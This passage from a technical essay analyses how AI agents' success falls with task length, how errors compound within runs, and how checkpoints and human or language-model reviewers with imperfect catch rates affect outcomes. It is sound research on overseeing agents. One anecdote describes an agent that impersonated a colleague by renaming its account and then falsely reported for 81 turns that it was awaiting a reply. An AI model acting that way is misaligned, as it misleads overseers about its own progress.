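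Suppose that at every task length, half the tasks are hard for an agent, with a half-life of 30 minutes, and half are easy, with a half-life of four hours. The hazard is constant within each task.

| Human time for the task | Success on hard tasks | Success on easy tasks | Success overall | Apparent hazard per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 71% | 96% | 83% | 0.69 |
| 1 hour | 25% | 84% | 55% | 0.45 |
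| 2 hours | 6% | 71% | 38% | 0.27 |
| 4 hours | 0.4% | 50% | 25% | 0.18 |
| 8 hours | almost 0 | 25% | 13% | 0.17 |

The apparent hazard computed from the overall success rate falls by three quarters. At 15 minutes, both groups contribute many successes. By four hours, nearly all the successes come from easy tasks, so the overall curve takes on their low hazard. A Weibull curve through the overall results at 15 minutes and eight hours has κ = 0.70, well inside the range that Hamilton found for leading models. Someone who saw only the overall column might conclude that the agent becomes more reliable as it works, but it does not do so on any task in the set.

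Demographers call this kind of hidden difference frailty. The frailest members of a population tend to die first, so the survivors look hardier with age even if no individual has become hardier.

### How much tasks of the same length differ

METR's tasks clearly do differ in difficulty for a given agent, even when they are the same length, because agents tend to get the same result each time they attempt a task. Nguyen and Fithian looked at the sets of repeated runs, each by one AI system on one task. If an agent's chance of success depended only on task length, about 60% of these sets should have been all successes or all failures, but 83% were.

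It is less clear how much tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a LessWrong post by Moss (2026), allowed for this variation by using item-response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates question difficulty and student ability together. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss calculated an 80% horizon of about 21 minutes on tasks of average difficulty for their length, but only 0.8 minutes for a task picked at random. METR's own figure was 15 minutes. The random-task figure is so much lower because very hard tasks pull the average success rate down more than very easy ones can raise it.

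Moss first argued that METR had measured the average-difficulty version and so overstated what agents can do by about a factor of ten. Thomas Kwa of METR replied that METR fits its curve to all the tasks at each length, hard and easy alike, which brings it closer to the random-task version. Moss withdrew his description of METR's method but still did not accept that it measured the random-task version. Barry suspected that Moss had also made the spread of difficulty too wide, because many of METR's human times are estimates and an error in an estimate looks like a difference in difficulty. Barry's own model, which treated the estimated times separately, gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's.

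Errors in human times also affect κ. Barry later found that about 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four of the true time, and about 80% of individual timed attempts were within a factor of three. If a task recorded as eight hours actually takes two, agents will complete it more often than expected for an eight-hour task. Such errors stretch out the curve and lower κ, even if every task has the same constant hazard per true minute.

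### What the curve rules out, and what it leaves open

A preprint from November 2026 works out how much one can infer from the curve alone. Its sole author is Ruiqi Zhao of the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, and it is separate from the checkpoint study by Zhao, Guo and colleagues. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, gives each task its own difficulty, Z, and a hazard that may rise or fall as the task proceeds. The chance of success on one task is

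p = e^(−Z(L/s)^k),

where s sets the time scale and k is the within-task counterpart of κ. The hazard within the task falls if k is below 1, stays constant if k = 1, and rises if k is above 1. The curve that METR observes is the average of p over all the values of Z.

Averaging over tasks of unequal difficulty can flatten a curve but not steepen it, so k must be at least κ. It can also be any amount larger, because for every k above κ, some spread of difficulty flattens the curve by the right amount. (The required Z follows a positive stable distribution with index κ/k, which exists only if the index is at most 1.) A curve with κ = 0.6 could thus come from equally difficult tasks whose hazard falls as they proceed (k = 0.6), from unequal tasks with a constant hazard (k = 1), or from still more unequal tasks whose hazard rises (k = 2). More data on single runs would not distinguish these cases,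 since all three produce the same curve. To illustrate this, Zhao simulated tasks that had a constant hazard and varied in difficulty, and a Weibull fit to the results gave κ = 0.53.

Hamilton's finding that κ is below 1 therefore sets only a lower bound on k. For log-logistic curves, the lower bound is β instead. GPT-5's fitted β in METR's older data release is 1.11, which, taken at face value, means that the hazard must rise within tasks. A Weibull curve with the same slope at the 50% point has κ = 0.80, which allows a falling, constant or rising hazard. Whether the hazard could be constant thus depends on which curve is used, even though the two fit about equally well.

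### What repeated runs add

Estimating k also requires knowing how much tasks differ in difficulty, which can be measured by running each task more than once. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time across a set of tasks. Two runs of the same task will both succeed 25% of the time if the agent has an even chance on every task, but 50% of the time if it always solves half the tasks and never solves the others. When runs agree more often, the tasks differ more in difficulty, and those differences account for more of the curve's flatness.

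Zhao turned this into a test. If two runs are independent, both succeed with probability p², and squaring p doubles the exponent in its formula. Multiplying the task length by 2^(1/k) also doubles the exponent. So the chance that two runs of a task of length L both succeed equals the chance that one run succeeds on a task of length 2^(1/k) × L.

With a constant hazard, this factor is exactly two. In the earlier example with hard and easy tasks, two runs of a one-hour task both succeed 38% of the time (the average of 0.25² and 0.84²), the same rate as single runs of two-hour tasks. A factor above two would indicate a falling hazard, and a factor below two a rising one. The test gives the right answer in this example, a constant hazard, even though the curve for single runs seems to show a falling one.

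The test can also use four runs instead of two. With a constant hazard, the 50% horizon for four successes out of four would be four times shorter than for a single success. Zhao cites an October 2026 preprint by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría, who found that it was 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter, averaged over models. This suggests a rising hazard, although Merlet Echavarría was studying reliability and did not draw that conclusion.

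### Zhao's reanalysis of METR's runs

Zhao applied the test to both of METR's public releases of individual runs, an older one for the original task suite and a newer one for the larger suite. He estimated 1/k, which is 1 for a constant hazard, above 1 for a falling one and below 1 for a rising one. Across more than 600 combinations of model and method, no 95% interval lay entirely above 1. Many of the combinations reuse the same runs, so they are far from independent. Zhao describes the result as a failure to detect a falling hazard and does not claim to have shown that there is none.

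For the leading models, those with horizons of at least 100 minutes, many intervals lay entirely below 1. How many depended on which runs and tasks he used:

| Runs and tasks used | Leading models with a rising hazard, older release | Leading models with a rising hazard, newer release |
|---|---|---|
| All runs | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| Only pairs of runs from different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Only tasks that METR timed people on | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |

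Runs that METR launched together may share a fault, such as a broken server. Their outcomes would then match for reasons unrelated to the task, and the test would wrongly indicate a rising hazard. Pairing runs from different batches avoids this error unless the fault persists from one batch to the next. The newer release had enough such pairs for only five leading models.

The last row shows the most serious weakness. In the newer release, the evidence for a rising hazard disappears when only tasks timed on real people are kept. Intervals tend to widen with fewer tasks, but the estimates also moved. Across all qualifying models, the median of 1/k was 0.66 with all tasks, 0.78 with tasks timed on people, and 0.98 with tasks whose times METR had estimated. Oddly, both parts of the data give a value closer to 1 than the whole does. Zhao suggests that errors in the human times or the mix of tasks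 might be responsible, but could not identify the cause.

The estimates also imply a suspiciously steep rise in the hazard. For GPT-5 in the older release, the comparison between batches gives a 1/k of 0.30, with an interval from 0.12 to 0.54. That makes k about 3.3, so the hazard would grow almost fivefold each time the agent's progress through a task doubled. An agent might deteriorate that fast, but Zhao suggests that a task's difficulty for an AI may instead grow faster than the time it takes a person. An eight-hour task could contain harder problems than any one-hour task, rather than more problems of the same kind. In that case k would be above 1 even if the agent's risk stayed constant throughout each task.

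The value of k describes what happens within a task only if a one-hour task is like the first hour of a longer one. Zhao calls this the prefix assumption, and it cannot be tested with METR's data. The analysis also assumes that repeated runs are independent (or at least runs in different batches), that the spread of difficulty is the same at every length, that METR's choice of which tasks to rerun was unrelated to the results, and that the curve across tasks is log-logistic. When Zhao tried dropping the last assumption, the intervals became too wide to be informative. He did not correct for the large number of intervals. The paper is a preprint, and he discloses that AI assistants did much of the mathematics, coding and drafting, though he checked the proofs and results himself.

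Nguyen and Fithian's work casts doubt on the log-logistic assumption in particular. Their flexible curve, which is flat between 2 and 30 minutes, predicted held-out results better than the best log-logistic curve on all 12 of their measures. If the curve described an agent's risk of failure during a single task, that risk would be considerable in the first two minutes, almost zero for the next 28, and then considerable again. It is hard to see why work would follow that pattern. A simpler explanation is that METR's two-minute tasks happen to be about as difficult for AI as its half-hour ones. Zhao got similar results for the leading models when he repeated his test without tasks under eight minutes, so the flat stretch probably doesn't explain all of his finding.

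### A test on mathematics problems

All of this evidence comes from METR's task suite. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (Holmes and Schmitt, 2026) tested the exponential curve on problems from Project Euler, a website that publishes computational mathematics problems with single-number answers and records how soon people solve them. The data covered 50 problems and 3,840 attempts by AI systems. Holmes and Schmitt defined the human time for each problem as the geometric mean of its five fastest solution times.

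For each system, Holmes and Schmitt sorted the problems by how long they take humans, divided them into six groups, and averaged the success rate in each. If the hazard is constant, the logarithm of the success rate falls in a straight line as tasks get longer, starting from a success rate of 100% for a task of zero length. The line fitted well for most systems, explaining a median of 92% of the variation between groups across 22 systems, and over 90% for 13 of them. For GPT-5.4, which had a half-life of about four hours, it explained 99.4%. It fitted much worse for GPT-5 (65%) and GPT-5.1 (47%), and they had no clear explanation for these exceptions.

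A good fit to six points is only weak evidence for the model. Holmes and Schmitt also left out any group in which a system solved nothing, because zero has no logarithm. Those groups would be the most likely to show whether success falls faster than an exponential on hard problems. The half-life for GPT-5.4 ranged from 3.8 to 5.0 hours depending on the number of groups. Project Euler problems also tend to depend on a single insight, with little left to get wrong afterwards, so they don't fit Ord's picture of a long chain of subtasks well. Holmes and Schmitt called their result "encouraging but not decisive".

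Zhao's argument applies here too. If the curve across problems is exponential, then κ = 1, and the hazard within a problem must be constant or rising. It could be constant only if all problems of the same length were equally hard, which seems unlikely for mathematics. A good exponential fit is therefore evidence against a falling hazard, but it does not show that the hazard is constant.

### Which claims about the constant rate survive

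Ord's exponential curve does not fit the way agents' success varies with length across METR's tasks. Agents fail short tasks and complete long ones more often than it predicts. On the curves that fit better, an agent attempting a task eight times as long as its horizon has between a 1% and 11% chance of success, compared with 0.4% on the exponential. The rule that doubling a task's length squares the chance of success is therefore too pessimistic beyond the horizon, and Ord was right to give it up, at least for these tasks.

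His conversions from 50% horizons to 99% and 99.9% horizons have held up no better, and neither the Weibull nor the log-logistic curve is a reliable replacement. A half-life is still a usable summary near 50% success. But even at 80% success, a one-hour 50% horizon shrinks to 19 minutes with a constant hazard and to nine minutes with a Weibull curve where κ = 0.6.

Nobody has refuted the narrower claim that an agent's hazard stays constant throughout a single task. Hamilton's curves are compatible with it, so Ord conceded too much when he concluded that the hazard declines as a task goes on. Zhao's evidence, the best on this question, somewhat favours a rising hazard for leading models. But it depends on assumptions that METR's data cannot confirm, and in the newer release the sign of a rise disappears when human times come only from real people. A constant rate is still a reasonable starting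 assumption for a single task, although there is now slightly more reason to think the true rate rises than falls.

Zhao proposes giving agents the same task cut off at several different lengths and running each version many times, which could settle whether the half-life model fits. Researchers can also score a run step by step. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) does this and reports that the hazard accelerates.

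## Do errors breed errors within a run, and what would that change?

METR's data show whether each run succeeded, but not where a failed run went wrong. Finding that out requires going through runs step by step, which Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) did for 2,518 agent runs in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*. Of these, 1,851 were computer-use tasks in a command-line terminal, 565 were repairs to real software repositories, and 102 were analyses of biological data. Runs in the two larger groups averaged about 30 steps and went up to 200. Most of them used models from 2025, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.

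### Marking the first mistake

A step consists of the agent's reasoning, the action it takes and the response it gets back. A step counted as wrong if it committed the agent to something (rather than just gathering information), was a bad choice given what the agent knew at the time, and led away from any path that could still solve the task. Two annotators independently looked for the first wrong step in each run, and a third settled disagreements. The first two agreed fairly well on where it was (Cohen's kappa of 0.73, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The biology runs have no labels beyond the first mistake, so the table covers only the two larger groups.

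| | Software engineering | Computer use |
|---|---|---|
| Next step is wrong after a correct step | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Next step is wrong after a wrong step | 40.4% | 58.1% |
| Runs with a first mistake that still solve the task | 72% | 19% |
| Failed runs that end on a step marked correct | 70.7% | 87.6% |

An agent is more than ten times as likely to err just after a wrong step as just after a correct one. Overall, in 69.5% of runs with a mistake, the agent doesn't go on to solve the task. That average mostly reflects computer use, which supplied about three quarters of those runs.

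Rahman and colleagues attribute the gap between the two domains to the feedback agents get. In software engineering, agents failed to catch the mistake through their own reasoning 76% of the time, but a failing test or an error message often exposed it, and a passing test confirmed the repair. Agents in the terminal usually noticed that something was wrong but had no comparable way to confirm a fix. Within each domain, agents that noticed their first mistake recovered about as often as those that did not. The researchers call these recovery figures "directional" because they rest on smaller samples than the rest of the study.

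In software engineering, runs with a step marked as wrong fail only slightly more often than runs without one. The published counts imply failure rates of about 28% and 24%. In computer use, the rates are about 81% and 50%. A reviewer who caught every marked mistake might therefore prevent few of the software failures, half of which contain no marked mistake. The software agents' tests may already catch many of the mistakes that a human checkpoint would.

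### How a step can be correct in a run already lost

These figures suggest a simple model with two states. An agent starts in a sound state, where it makes errors at a low rate. An error moves it into a damaged state, where further errors are common.

But the damaged state must last longer than the visible errors. After a wrong step in software engineering, the next step is correct about 60% of the time, so a streak of wrong steps lasts 1.7 steps on average. In computer use, the average streak is 2.4 steps. If the damage ended with the streak, nearly every run would recover, but four out of five computer-use runs that contain a mistake fail.

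An agent's step can be sensible given what the agent believes, even if that belief is wrong. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, describe an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague and waited. For the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was still waiting for a reply. Waiting is reasonable after asking the right person, so a reviewer who looked only at the latest step could easily have missed the error.

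Across software engineering and computer use, about 84% of failed runs end on a step that looks correct. The figure is this high partly because of the definitions, since a failed run with no marked mistake counts as ending on a correct step. Excluding those runs lowers the share to roughly 40% in software engineering and just under 80% in computer use. Even at these lower shares, a last step that looks correct is poor evidence that the run went well.

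Wang and colleagues also traced the fault to its origin in 95 failed runs, most of them by teams of agents answering research questions. In 74 runs, agents kept and reused the faulty plan, belief or result. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response fully removed it. Typically, the agents' new plan changed the next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem. A language model annotated the runs, and nobody has yet measured how well its judgments match people's. Still, both studies suggest that pointing out an error is not enough unless someone also removes what it left behind.

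### Do errors cause errors, or do they just cluster?

The jump from 3% to 40% does not prove that one error causes the next, because pooling runs with different error rates can produce the same pattern, just as pooling unequal tasks can make the hazard appear to fall. Suppose an agent errs on 1% of steps in nine runs out of ten and on 40% of steps in the tenth, where the task is too hard for it, and that errors within each run are independent. Across all the runs, the next step is wrong 3.5% of the time after a correct step and 33% of the time after a wrong one.

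Such an extreme split probably isn't the whole explanation. A run with a 40% error rate per step would make its first mistake within two or three steps on average, but the median first mistake in the failed software runs came around step 14. But difficulty could also vary within a run, so that several errors fall in the same difficult stretch.

*Capable but Unreliable* (2026) found that one step off the usual solution path raised by 22.7 percentage points the chance that the next step would be off it too. The corresponding gaps in the table above are 37 and 53 points, but the measures aren't equivalent, since an agent can leave the usual path without making an error.

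For a fixed overall error rate, clustering errors in some runs makes long tasks more likely to succeed. The mixed runs in the example above have an average error rate of 4.9%. If every run had that rate, 37% of 20-step tasks would be free of errors, but with the errors concentrated in a few bad runs, 74% are. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) argues the opposite, that positively correlated errors make failure on long tasks exponentially more likely than independent errors do. Correlation lowers success only if it comes with a higher error rate, as it would if each mistake caused more mistakes.

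### Models that see their own mistakes

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested whether errors cause further errors by planting errors in models' records, as described in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. The model then received one word per turn and had to add that word's number to a running total. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right amount to its previous total, even if that total was wrong.

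Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones, some of them wrong, and measured its accuracy at turn 100. The more errors the record contained, the less accurate the model became. Differences in difficulty could not explain this result, because the researchers chose the error rate themselves. They call the effect self-conditioning and suggest that a model trained to predict the most likely continuation of a text will tend to continue an error-filled record with more errors. Larger models handled long records better, but even those with more than 200 billion parameters did worse when their records contained more errors.

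By contrast, Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were equally accurate at turn 100 no matter how many earlier answers were wrong, even when all of them were. Their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Reinforcement learning may also have trained them to seek the right answer rather than continue the pattern. Since leading agents in late 2026 usually reason before they act, earlier errors probably affect their later accuracy less than in the models that showed the effect most clearly. But the test covered only one family of reasoning models, and an agent on a real task usually has to refer back to its earlier work.

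Reasoning also doesn't correct errors already in the work. In the addition task, a model that correctly adds the next number to a wrong total still has a wrong total. Similarly, an agent that reasons well from a corrupted file still carries the file's errors into its work.

Sinha and colleagues looked for self-conditioning in annotated failures from three more realistic agent benchmarks. They estimated that 20% of failures on GAIA (general assistant questions), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text-based simulation) resembled it, but noted that judging individual steps on such tasks is subjective. Asking models to recheck their totals gave mixed results, but showing them only their most recent turns helped. A reset that restores the files but leaves the failed attempt in the agent's record may therefore solve only part of the problem.

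### Falling accuracy under a constant hazard

Errors can breed errors without the hazard rising during a run, because what happens after a fatal error does not affect the hazard. Suppose any error ruins the run, and an agent has a 3% chance of erring at each step until its first error and a 40% chance at each step after it. The hazard is 3% at every step, so success falls exponentially with length, as in Ord's model. But average accuracy across all runs falls from 97% at the first step to 75% at the thirtieth, because by then more than half the runs already contain an error.

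This can explain two findings in Shubhra Mittal's *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* that otherwise seem to conflict. Mittal ran nine models on four kinds of synthetic task, with 10,664 runs in total. Success fell geometrically with the number of steps, as a constant hazard predicts, in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. Yet in long runs, average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last. Mittal took this as a rising hazard, but the average includes steps after the first error, so the rate of first errors could still have been constant.

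One of the four tasks gives better evidence of a rising hazard. The agent had to follow a hidden chain of links by inspecting one at a time. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded 87% of the time on chains of eight links. With a constant hazard, it should have succeeded 76% of the time on chains of 16, but it succeeded only 13% of the time. Each rate probably rests on about 15 runs, since all the published rates are multiples of one fifteenth, but the gap is too large to be due to chance.

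These results may not carry over to current agents. The models tested were small or old by late 2026 standards, including GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and a Llama model with about a billion parameters. The paper's projections for longer tasks are also unreliable. Under a geometric law, its average step reliability of 0.61 gives 2% success over eight steps, but the paper gives 42%.

In the two-state picture, an error either ruins a run or does no lasting harm. *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of coding agents, distinguishes temporary errors from chains of errors that agents never recover from. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proposes a suitable mathematical model, in which a run moves among intermediate states until it reaches success or fatal failure. Suppose a sound run has a 2% chance of being damaged at each step, and a damaged run has a 10% chance of being repaired and a 10%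 chance of being lost. No run is lost at the first step, because none is damaged yet. The hazard then climbs to about 0.9% after ten steps and levels off just below 1%. A delay between damage and loss can therefore make the hazard rise early in a run, even if the agent does not become more error-prone.

First mistakes often come early, but this does not show that the hazard falls. Wang and colleagues found that the median fault in their main collection occurred 18% of the way through the run. A constant hazard would produce the same median if tasks were a little over five half-lives long. On an eight-hour task with a one-hour half-life, half of all failed runs go wrong in the first hour, because few runs last long enough to fail later.

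### What a fresh start does under each hazard shape

Whether the hazard falls or rises affects how a checkpoint should work. On a Weibull curve, an agent completes a single task with probability 2^(−(L/h)^k), where k is below 1 if the hazard falls and above 1 if it rises. Assume for now that the hazard depends on how long the agent has been working, so that a new session with a clean record returns it to its starting value. If n sessions each do an equal share of the task, and all of them must succeed, the chance of success is

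[2^(−(L/(nh))^k)]^n = 2^(−n^(1−k) × (L/h)^k).

The fresh starts multiply the exponent by n^(1−k). When the hazard falls over time, this factor is above 1, so fresh starts lower the chance of success. They make no difference when the hazard is constant, because the factor is 1, and they help when the hazard rises, because the factor is below 1. The table applies this to an eight-hour task and a one-hour horizon.

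| | Falling hazard (k = 0.6) | Constant hazard (k = 1) | Rising hazard (k = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success in one unbroken run | 9% | 0.4% | 1 in 6.5 million |
| Success with eight fresh starts and no review | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Expected work, reviewing only the finished task | 89 hours | 2,048 hours | 52 million hours |
| Expected work, hourly reviews, same session continues | 11 hours | 16 hours | 70 hours |
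| Expected work, hourly reviews, fresh session every hour | 16 hours | 16 hours | 16 hours |

Eight fresh starts without review succeed equally often in all three cases, because each session lasts exactly one horizon and so has a 50% chance of success. With a falling hazard, restarting lowers the success rate from 9% to 0.4%, because each new session repeats the risky early stretch.

The last two rows assume perfect reviews and free resets, as in the earlier arithmetic. If the same session continues, a rejection returns the agent to its condition at the last accepted checkpoint, and its hazard resumes from there. Hourly reviews then save a lot of work in every case, even with a falling hazard. They are most valuable with a rising hazard, because an unchecked run is then so unlikely to succeed.

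Fresh sessions add five hours if the hazard falls and save 54 if it rises. A fresh session after each accepted segment looks like the safer choice, because nobody knows which is right for current agents and the evidence slightly favours a rise. This holds only if the handover loses little, which is not guaranteed. Shortening the record helped the models in Sinha and colleagues' study, where the task required only the latest total. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, however, success fell more steeply with the number of steps when models saw only a shortened history and a summary of the current state. A new session probably needs the reasons behind the accepted work as well as the files.

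Starting a new session also makes no difference if the failure rate changes because the task gets harder or easier. If the last hour of a job is the hardest, it is just as hard for a new session.

### Why differences between tasks carry no penalty

Hamilton's curves, with κ below 1, are evidence against splitting a long task among fresh sessions only if each agent's failure rate fell as it worked. If the curves flatten because some tasks are easier than others, fresh starts do no harm.

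In the earlier example of hard tasks (a half-life of 30 minutes) and easy ones (four hours), the agent completes 13% of the eight-hour tasks, and splitting the work into eight one-hour sessions doesn't change that rate. If the task is easy, each session has an 84% chance of success, so the eight sessions together complete 25% of the easy tasks and almost none of the hard ones. Raising the agent's overall one-hour success rate of 55% to the eighth power gives only 0.8%, because that calculation wrongly treats each session as drawing a new task at random when all eight work on the same one.

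### When to check

If every segment starts a fresh session, evenly spaced checks are best whether the hazard falls, stays constant or rises, provided that the change comes from the agent rather than the task. If one session continues throughout, the best timing depends on the shape of the hazard. With a single check during the eight-hour task, expected work is lowest when the check comes at about three hours for a falling hazard (k = 0.6), four hours for a constant one (k = 1) and five hours for a rising one (k = 1.5). For the falling hazard, checking at three hours instead of four only reduces expected work from 29 hours to 26. For the rising hazard, checking at five hours instead of four reduces it from about 102,000 hours to 20,000, though a single check is plainly far too few.

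Differences between tasks are another reason to check early, because the first result helps show whether a task is hard or easy. If hard and easy tasks are equally common, a task whose first hour passes review has a 77% chance of being easy, and one whose first hour fails has an 82% chance of being hard. If a review costs as much as five minutes of agent work, the best interval between checks is 12 minutes for the hard tasks and 39 for the easy ones. A reviewer can therefore start with frequent checks and space them out as segments pass, even if the agent is no more reliable than when it began.

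## How much of the gain is left when reviewers miss mistakes?

So far, we have assumed that the reviewer rejects every flawed segment and accepts every sound one. Real reviewers miss some errors and raise some false alarms. The catch rate, d, is the probability that a review rejects a flawed segment. The false-alarm rate, f, is the probability that it rejects a sound one.

### What an acceptance is worth

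Suppose each attempt at a segment is sound with probability s. The reviewer accepts a sound attempt with probability 1 − f and a flawed one with probability 1 − d, and the agent keeps trying until the reviewer accepts something. The accepted segment is then sound with probability

q = s(1 − f) / [s(1 − f) + (1 − s)(1 − d)].

For example, if an agent with a half-life of one hour makes 100 attempts at one-hour segments, about 50 will be sound and 50 flawed. A reviewer with d = 90% and f = 10% accepts 45 of the sound ones and 5 of the flawed ones, so 90% of the accepted segments are sound. Zhao and colleagues proved the same formula for agents that work in discrete steps.

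The finished task is sound only if every accepted segment is sound. For L/τ segments, the probability of this is q^(L/τ). The table gives this probability for the eight-hour task and the one-hour half-life, assuming no false alarms. With no review, it is 0.4%.

| Review after every | d = 50% | d = 90% | d = 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours (finished task only) | 0.8% | 4% | 28% |
| 4 hours | 1.4% | 16% | 76% |
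| 2 hours | 3% | 35% | 89% |
| 1 hour | 4% | 47% | 92% |
| 30 minutes | 5% | 52% | 94% |
| Almost continuously | 6% | 57% | 95% |

A bad schedule only wastes work if the reviewer is perfect, but if the reviewer misses mistakes, the schedule also affects whether the final result is sound. The agent gets only one four-hour segment in 16 right, so the reviewer sees 15 flawed attempts for every sound one. At d = 90%, the reviewer accepts an average of 1.5 of those 15, so an accepted segment is more likely to be flawed than sound.

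### A longer half-life

The odds that an accepted segment is flawed are

(1 − q)/q = [(1 − s)/s] × [(1 − d)/(1 − f)].

For a very short segment, (1 − s)/s is close to λτ, the chance of an error in it. Frequent reviews with catch rate d and false alarm rate f therefore reduce the hazard from λ to λ(1 − d)/(1 − f), which multiplies the half-life by (1 − f)/(1 − d). Without false alarms, a 90% catch rate lengthens a one-hour half-life to ten hours, and a 50% catch rate lengthens it to two.

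The chance of success still falls exponentially with the length of the task, but more slowly than without reviews. If reviewers catch 90% of mistakes (d = 90%), an agent that completes 57% of eight-hour tasks completes 6% of 40-hour ones. High reliability also requires a very good reviewer. For a 90% chance of success on the eight-hour task with hourly reviews, d has to be 98.7%.

False alarms waste time and can also introduce errors, because the agent has to redo a sound segment and the reviewer may miss a mistake in the new attempt. A reviewer who rejects sound and flawed work equally often (f = d) leaves the half-life unchanged, however strict they are. A high catch rate therefore doesn't show that a reviewer helps unless the false-alarm rate is also known.

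When a reviewer misses mistakes, the agent also does less work before the run ends, because flawed segments get through instead of being redone. With hourly reviews, the eight-hour task takes 16 hours of agent work if the reviewer is perfect, 14.5 hours at d = 90% and 10.7 hours at d = 50%. But the result is more likely to be flawed. If a perfect test at the end sends every flawed result back to the beginning, the agent needs 31 hours of work on average at d = 90% and 273 hours at d = 50%. Without hourly reviews it would need 2,048. So even a reviewer who misses half of all flawed segments saves 87% of the work, provided someone can tell at the end whether the result is sound.

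### Independent misses and hidden errors

The formula assumes every flawed segment is equally likely to be caught, but some reviewers catch more than others. Suppose half of them catch 90% of flawed segments and the other half catch 10%, and each task has one reviewer throughout. The average catch rate is 50%, but with hourly reviews 24% of eight-hour tasks succeed, compared with 4% if every reviewer caught 50%. Nearly all the successes come from tasks with a good reviewer. Using the average catch rate therefore underestimates how many tasks will succeed overall, but it overestimates the success rate of tasks with a poor reviewer.

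A second reviewer helps most if the two make unrelated mistakes. Zhao and colleagues showed that when several independent checks must all accept a piece of work, each check multiplies the odds that accepted work contains an error by (1 − d)/(1 − f). Two independent reviewers who each catch half of all errors would together catch 75%. But if half the errors are easy and half are hard, and each reviewer catches 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones, the two together catch only 59%. Each reviewer still catches 50% overall, but both tend to miss the same hard errors.

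The formula also assumes, often too pessimistically, that an error missed once stays hidden for good. A bug from the first hour may break something in the third, and a reviewer who looks at the work again may see what they overlooked before. Suppose every later review has the same chance d of exposing an old error, and the reviewer then returns the agent to the last sound state. An error in the first hour can then be caught at any of eight reviews, but one in the last hour only at the final review. With hourly reviews, the chance of success on the eight-hour task rises from 4% to 42% at d = 50%, and from 47% to 90% at d = 90%.

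These are best cases, because a reviewer who misses an error once may well miss it at every later checkpoint. The gain also depends on working out when the error began, since otherwise nobody knows how far back to go.

### How well language models judge an agent's work

Rahman and colleagues also tested automated reviewers on the annotated runs that supplied the evidence on how errors spread. They gave six leading models the task and full transcript of each run, and asked them to identify the first wrong step or report that there was none. Of the 1,423 runs, 885 contained a mistake. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on the flawed software runs, finding the exact step in 26.8% of them, and GPT-5.5 did best on the flawed computer-use runs, finding it in 32.3%.

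These figures measure how often the models located the first mistake exactly, not how often a reviewer would catch a bad segment. A reviewer at a checkpoint can reject a bad segment for the wrong reason, or without knowing where it went wrong, and the agent still gets another try. Many of the models' answers were also close. GPT-5.5 came within three steps of the first mistake in 49% of the flawed software runs. Exact location matters more when an old error is found and someone has to choose which saved state to return to.

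The same test also measured how often each model recognised that a run contained a mistake at all, which is closer to d. The false-alarm rates below follow from the published precision figures and the numbers of flawed and sound software runs. The last column applies the half-life formula to each pair of rates.

| Judge, on software runs | Finds the exact first mistake | Flags a flawed run (d) | Flags a sound run (f) | Half-life multiplied by |
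|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 22% | 82% | 55% | 2.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 27% | 71% | 48% | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 18% | 66% | 39% | 1.8 |
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 19% | 74% | 55% | 1.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 12% | 62% | 34% | 1.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7% | 32% | 17% | 1.2 |

GPT-5.5 catches 82% of flawed runs but also flags more than half of the sound ones, so it multiplies the half-life by only 2.5. If it raised no false alarms, the same catch rate would multiply the half-life by more than five.

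The judges caught more of the flawed runs on computer use. GPT-5.5 flagged 98% of them, enough to multiply the half-life by about nine, but it also flagged 80% of sound runs. An agent with such a reviewer would need to produce five sound versions of each segment, on average, to get one accepted.

All these rates are for whole runs of about 30 steps, not segments of a longer task. The judges could only read transcripts, whereas a reviewing agent at a real checkpoint could run the code. Some of the judges are no longer among the best models available.

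Training helps reviewers find mistakes. Rahman and colleagues trained Scout, a small four-billion-parameter model, to label every step of a run as correct or incorrect, and it located first mistakes more accurately than the much larger judges. They then used it to choose among several finished attempts at the same task. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, Scout's choices succeeded 90.2% of the time, compared with 84.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro's choices from the same attempts and 81.8% for the best single agent without any selection. The gain was much smaller on the software benchmark SWE-bench Verified, where Scout's choices succeeded 78.0% of the time and the best single agent succeeded 76.8% of the time. Picking the best of several finished runs is easier than deciding whether one unfinished run is sound, because the judge only has to rank the attempts correctly.

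### How often people find an agent's mistakes

The most direct evidence on human reviewers comes from *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), in which 36 people with at least basic Python skills each used a coding agent to complete six short programming tasks. The agent's code was correct on two tasks, failed the supplied tests on two, and passed those tests despite containing a defect on the other two. Participants were told in the instructions that the tests covered only basic functionality.

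Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results, or 39%. They recognised about four more but failed to fix them. A reviewer only needs to recognise a defect to send the work back, so these cases also count towards d, which brings the catch rate to around 45%. The defects varied widely in difficulty, so participants fixed 75% of them on one task and 8% on another.

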